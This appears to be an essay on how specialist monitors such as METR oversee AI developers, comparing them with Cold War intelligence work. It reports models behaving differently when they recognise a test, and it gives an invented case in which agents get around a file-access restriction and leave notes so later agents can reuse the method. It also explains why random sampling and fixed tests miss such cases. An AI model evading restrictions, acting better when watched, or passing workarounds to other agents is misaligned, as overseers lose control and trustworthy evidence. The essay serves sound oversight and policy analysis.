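A monitor with a standing list of tests can miss anything not on the list. OpenAI's hacking tests, for example, were not meant to measure whether agents would stay inside the test environment. METR asked broader questions in its two assessments. To answer "Could the agents inside this company escape control?", an evaluator can examine access permissions, monitoring software or anything else relevant.

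Even a specialist with a fixed question can be surprised by the answer. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evaluators changed their minds because they had seen non-public data.

The tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. In a November 2026 post, METR wrote that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to do them. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the figure would grow about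 tenfold, to some 270 hours. To set a fair test at that length, METR would have to pay a skilled person for nearly seven working weeks to do one task once.

Some models also notice when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic, the British institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, all found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model remarked on the test or refused to go on about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of suspicion, it behaved badly more often in some cases, but still did at least as well as its predecessors. An evaluator can get round this problem by reading records of the model's ordinary work, which a tester with only a copy of the model cannot do.

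#### Somebody who can read the reports

Specialist monitors have so far helped most clearly by providing the kind of expert reading that the CIA's abstracts of Soviet journals lacked in 1952. Developers were already publishing reports on the risks of their models, and METR read those reports closely.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied both the full report and the public version. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's latest report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI doing AI research, because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and unclear questions. METR then agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's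 mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report understated how fast AI development was speeding up.

An official in California's Office of Emergency Services who received the same report would have had little chance of noticing this. The official would have needed to know that a survey of colleagues is poor evidence of speed and, for the last finding, would also have needed the private data. Employing a few competent readers in that office would cost little compared with a full inspectorate. Without them, the incident reports California already receives are much less useful than they could be, although such readers could not replace access.

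### Where the comparison breaks down

A regulator can demand records such as test logs from an AI developer, question its staff, and fine it for lying. These powers remove the hardest problem the CIA had, which was getting information from people with no legal obligation to provide it, such as Soviet missile designers. This is a good reason not to copy the CIA's practice of cultivating sources for years.

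However, the developer knows it is being watched and can prepare. It can decide which model to call its most capable, steer visitors to its most careful team, or move an awkward discussion into a privileged conversation with lawyers. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them. R. V. Jones did not have this problem with the crashed German bombers, because nobody had arranged them for him to find.

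Monitors can reduce this advantage by arriving unannounced, choosing their own samples and talking to staff without a manager present. METR asked developers in October 2026 to allow private staff interviews. Legal powers would help most with these measures, because a company that grants access voluntarily will seldom include what it would rather hide.

Monitors of AI developers also need to serve a wider audience than the CIA did. The CIA reported to a small number of officials with clearances and had no duty to inform anyone else, whereas AI developers are monitored in large part because the public carries the risk. An evaluator who has seen everything but can publish little serves a government well enough if the government reads the findings. If no government does, most of what the evaluator has learned helps only the company.

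### One warning sign

An invented case shows how the designs would work together. A developer uses AI agents to maintain its own software, and last month they carried out 100,000 jobs. In 12 of them, an agent got around a restriction on what it could open and saved a note about the method in a shared folder, where later agents read it. The agents finished all the jobs properly, and no one outside the company was affected.

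Under general reporting alone, an engineer finds one of the notes while clearing disk space. She takes it for a bug and either deletes it or mentions it to a busy manager. The company's lawyers see no death, injury or clear deception, so they report nothing. If she did write to the state, an official would learn only that some software had left files in a folder.

With specialists alone, resident evaluators put the model through their usual tests. The tests give every agent an empty folder, so there are no old notes to find and no later agents to read new ones. The model passes. The evaluators also read 500 of the month's jobs, picked at random. Each of the 12 odd jobs has a 0.5% chance of being in that sample, so their chance of seeing at least one is

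1 − 0.995^12 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to read some 22,000 jobs. At ten minutes each, that is about two years' work for one person. Software could search all 100,000 in an afternoon if anybody knew what to search for.

When the two work together, the engineer shows the note to an evaluator she met in the canteen. The evaluator sees that one agent has taught another to get past a restriction, which is much more serious than a stray file. She searches for every file that one agent wrote and another opened, and finds all 12 by evening. Neither woman could have done this alone, and the evaluator needed only half an hour of the engineer's time.

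Several things could still go wrong. The engineer may keep the note to herself because she has heard about colleagues who lost their jobs after talking to outsiders. The company may consider the folder part of its confidential architecture. The evaluator may report all 12 jobs to a manager who leaves the agents running because no one has decided who can turn them off.
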